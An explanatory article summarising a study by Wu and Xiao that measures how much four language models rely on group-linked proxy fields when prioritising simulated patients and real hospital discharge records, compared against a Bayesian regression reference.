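Language models can also judge people from written descriptions. Auditors often test such a model by changing a detail that correlates with race or sex and checking whether the answer changes, but a changed answer can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model is choosing which of two patients to treat first, and its choice changes when one patient's description is changed to include a different neighbourhood and a dusty job. Dust can damage lungs, so the model may be responding sensibly to medical evidence, or it may be responding to a detail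 that predicts nothing.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, simulated patients so that they would know how much each field in a patient's record should matter. In their main test, each patient has twelve numerical fields. Eight always help predict the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies, whose values tend to be higher in one of two hidden groups. The researchers set whether, and how strongly, the proxies predict risk, and they never give the model the patient's group.

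They measure reliance in four steps:

1. Show the model a pair of patients and ask which should have priority.
2. Replace one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have in the first group, then with those for the second, and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Repeat each version with the two patients in the opposite order, so that a preference for whoever comes first cancels out.
4. Average over 99 pairs. Reliance is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model picks the patient with the second group's values and with the first group's.

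Wu and Xiao then apply the same replacements to two reference methods. One uses the true formula for risk. The other is a Bayesian linear regression that estimates the formula from the same 80 labelled examples given in the language model's prompt. They call the language model's reliance "excess" if it is clearly above the reference and a "shortfall" if it is clearly below. If the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, they report "no resolved difference". This result is consistent with warranted reliance but does not prove it, because 99 pairs give wide intervals. For example, one estimate of 16 points has an interval from 9 to 22.

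### What the four models did

Wu and Xiao first made the proxies useless for predicting risk. With 80 examples and neutral field names that resembled biomarkers, the regression's average reliance on the proxies was zero, but all four language models relied on them (second column of the table). The last two columns come from a test in which Wu and Xiao sorted each proxy into four bands, labelled either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. The regression's reliance in that test was −5 points.

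| Model | Numbers, points | Ordered levels, points | Arbitrary codes, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

Both kinds of label contain the same information, but all four models relied more on the ordered levels, although for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. The models seem to treat a higher level as a sign of greater need even when nothing in the examples supports this. A model that does this will favour whichever group has higher values, without inferring anything about the group.

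Wu and Xiao then made the proxies increasingly predictive, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. On average across Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen, reliance rose by only 0.05 points for each one-point increase in the regression's reliance. When the researchers repeated the test on GPT, its reliance rose by 0.28 points for each one-point increase, with a wide interval from 0.05 to 0.53.

Counting changed decisions does not show whether a model's reliance on proxies is warranted. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the proxies predicted nothing, and almost all of it was excess. Its reliance was 21 points when the regression's was 23, which was about right. An audit that only counted changed decisions would have treated these two results as nearly the same.

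Mutual information would not have distinguished them either. For two groups of equal size and an overall selection rate of one half, gaps of 24 and 21 percentage points correspond to 0.042 and 0.032 bits. Neither figure shows how much of the dependence the medical evidence supports.

A model that added up all the numbers it saw would behave similarly, since its reliance would stay constant however well the proxies predicted risk. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the names of the fields also mattered. In the clearest case of under-reliance, when the proxies were predictive and the prompt contained no examples, names that referred to neighbourhoods and occupations moved Sonnet's reliance 10 to 12 points below the true formula's. The models may have learned to be cautious about such fields, or they may have interpreted the names differently. For instance, a higher "community health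 index" suggests a healthier area, although the prompt stated that higher values meant greater severity.

A hospital that checked only how often the model ranked patients correctly would have missed these problems. In two tests with different sets of examples, Sonnet ranked 27% and 26% of the pairs wrongly, but its reliance was +10 points in one test and −8 in the other.

Wu and Xiao gave the regression the correct type of formula and the amount of random noise in the examples, neither of which the language models knew. These advantages make the regression a demanding standard when the proxies are predictive. They matter less when the proxies are useless, because anyone who knew the truth would then not rely on them at all.

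### A test with hospital records

Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on American hospital records from 1999 to 2008. The model had to choose which of two discharged patients to call first. The proxies were the patient's insurance type and source of admission, neither of which has a natural order. The researchers replaced them with values typical of the other race, given the patient's clinical details. Across 1,200 pairs, Sonnet's average reliance was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9.

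That average is weak evidence of how the model responds when the fields change, because the replacement altered the insurance or admission source in only 379 pairs. In those pairs the average was still only 0.5 points, but increases and decreases could have cancelled out.

A further test suggests that the model did respond to insurance. The researchers changed only the patient's insurer, from the private Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. They also altered the risk formula so that Medicaid patients had a higher risk. This justified a reliance of 10 points, but Sonnet's reliance was 40 points. A model can therefore have a near-zero average for typical differences between races and still over-react strongly to one detail, so an auditor has to test for both.
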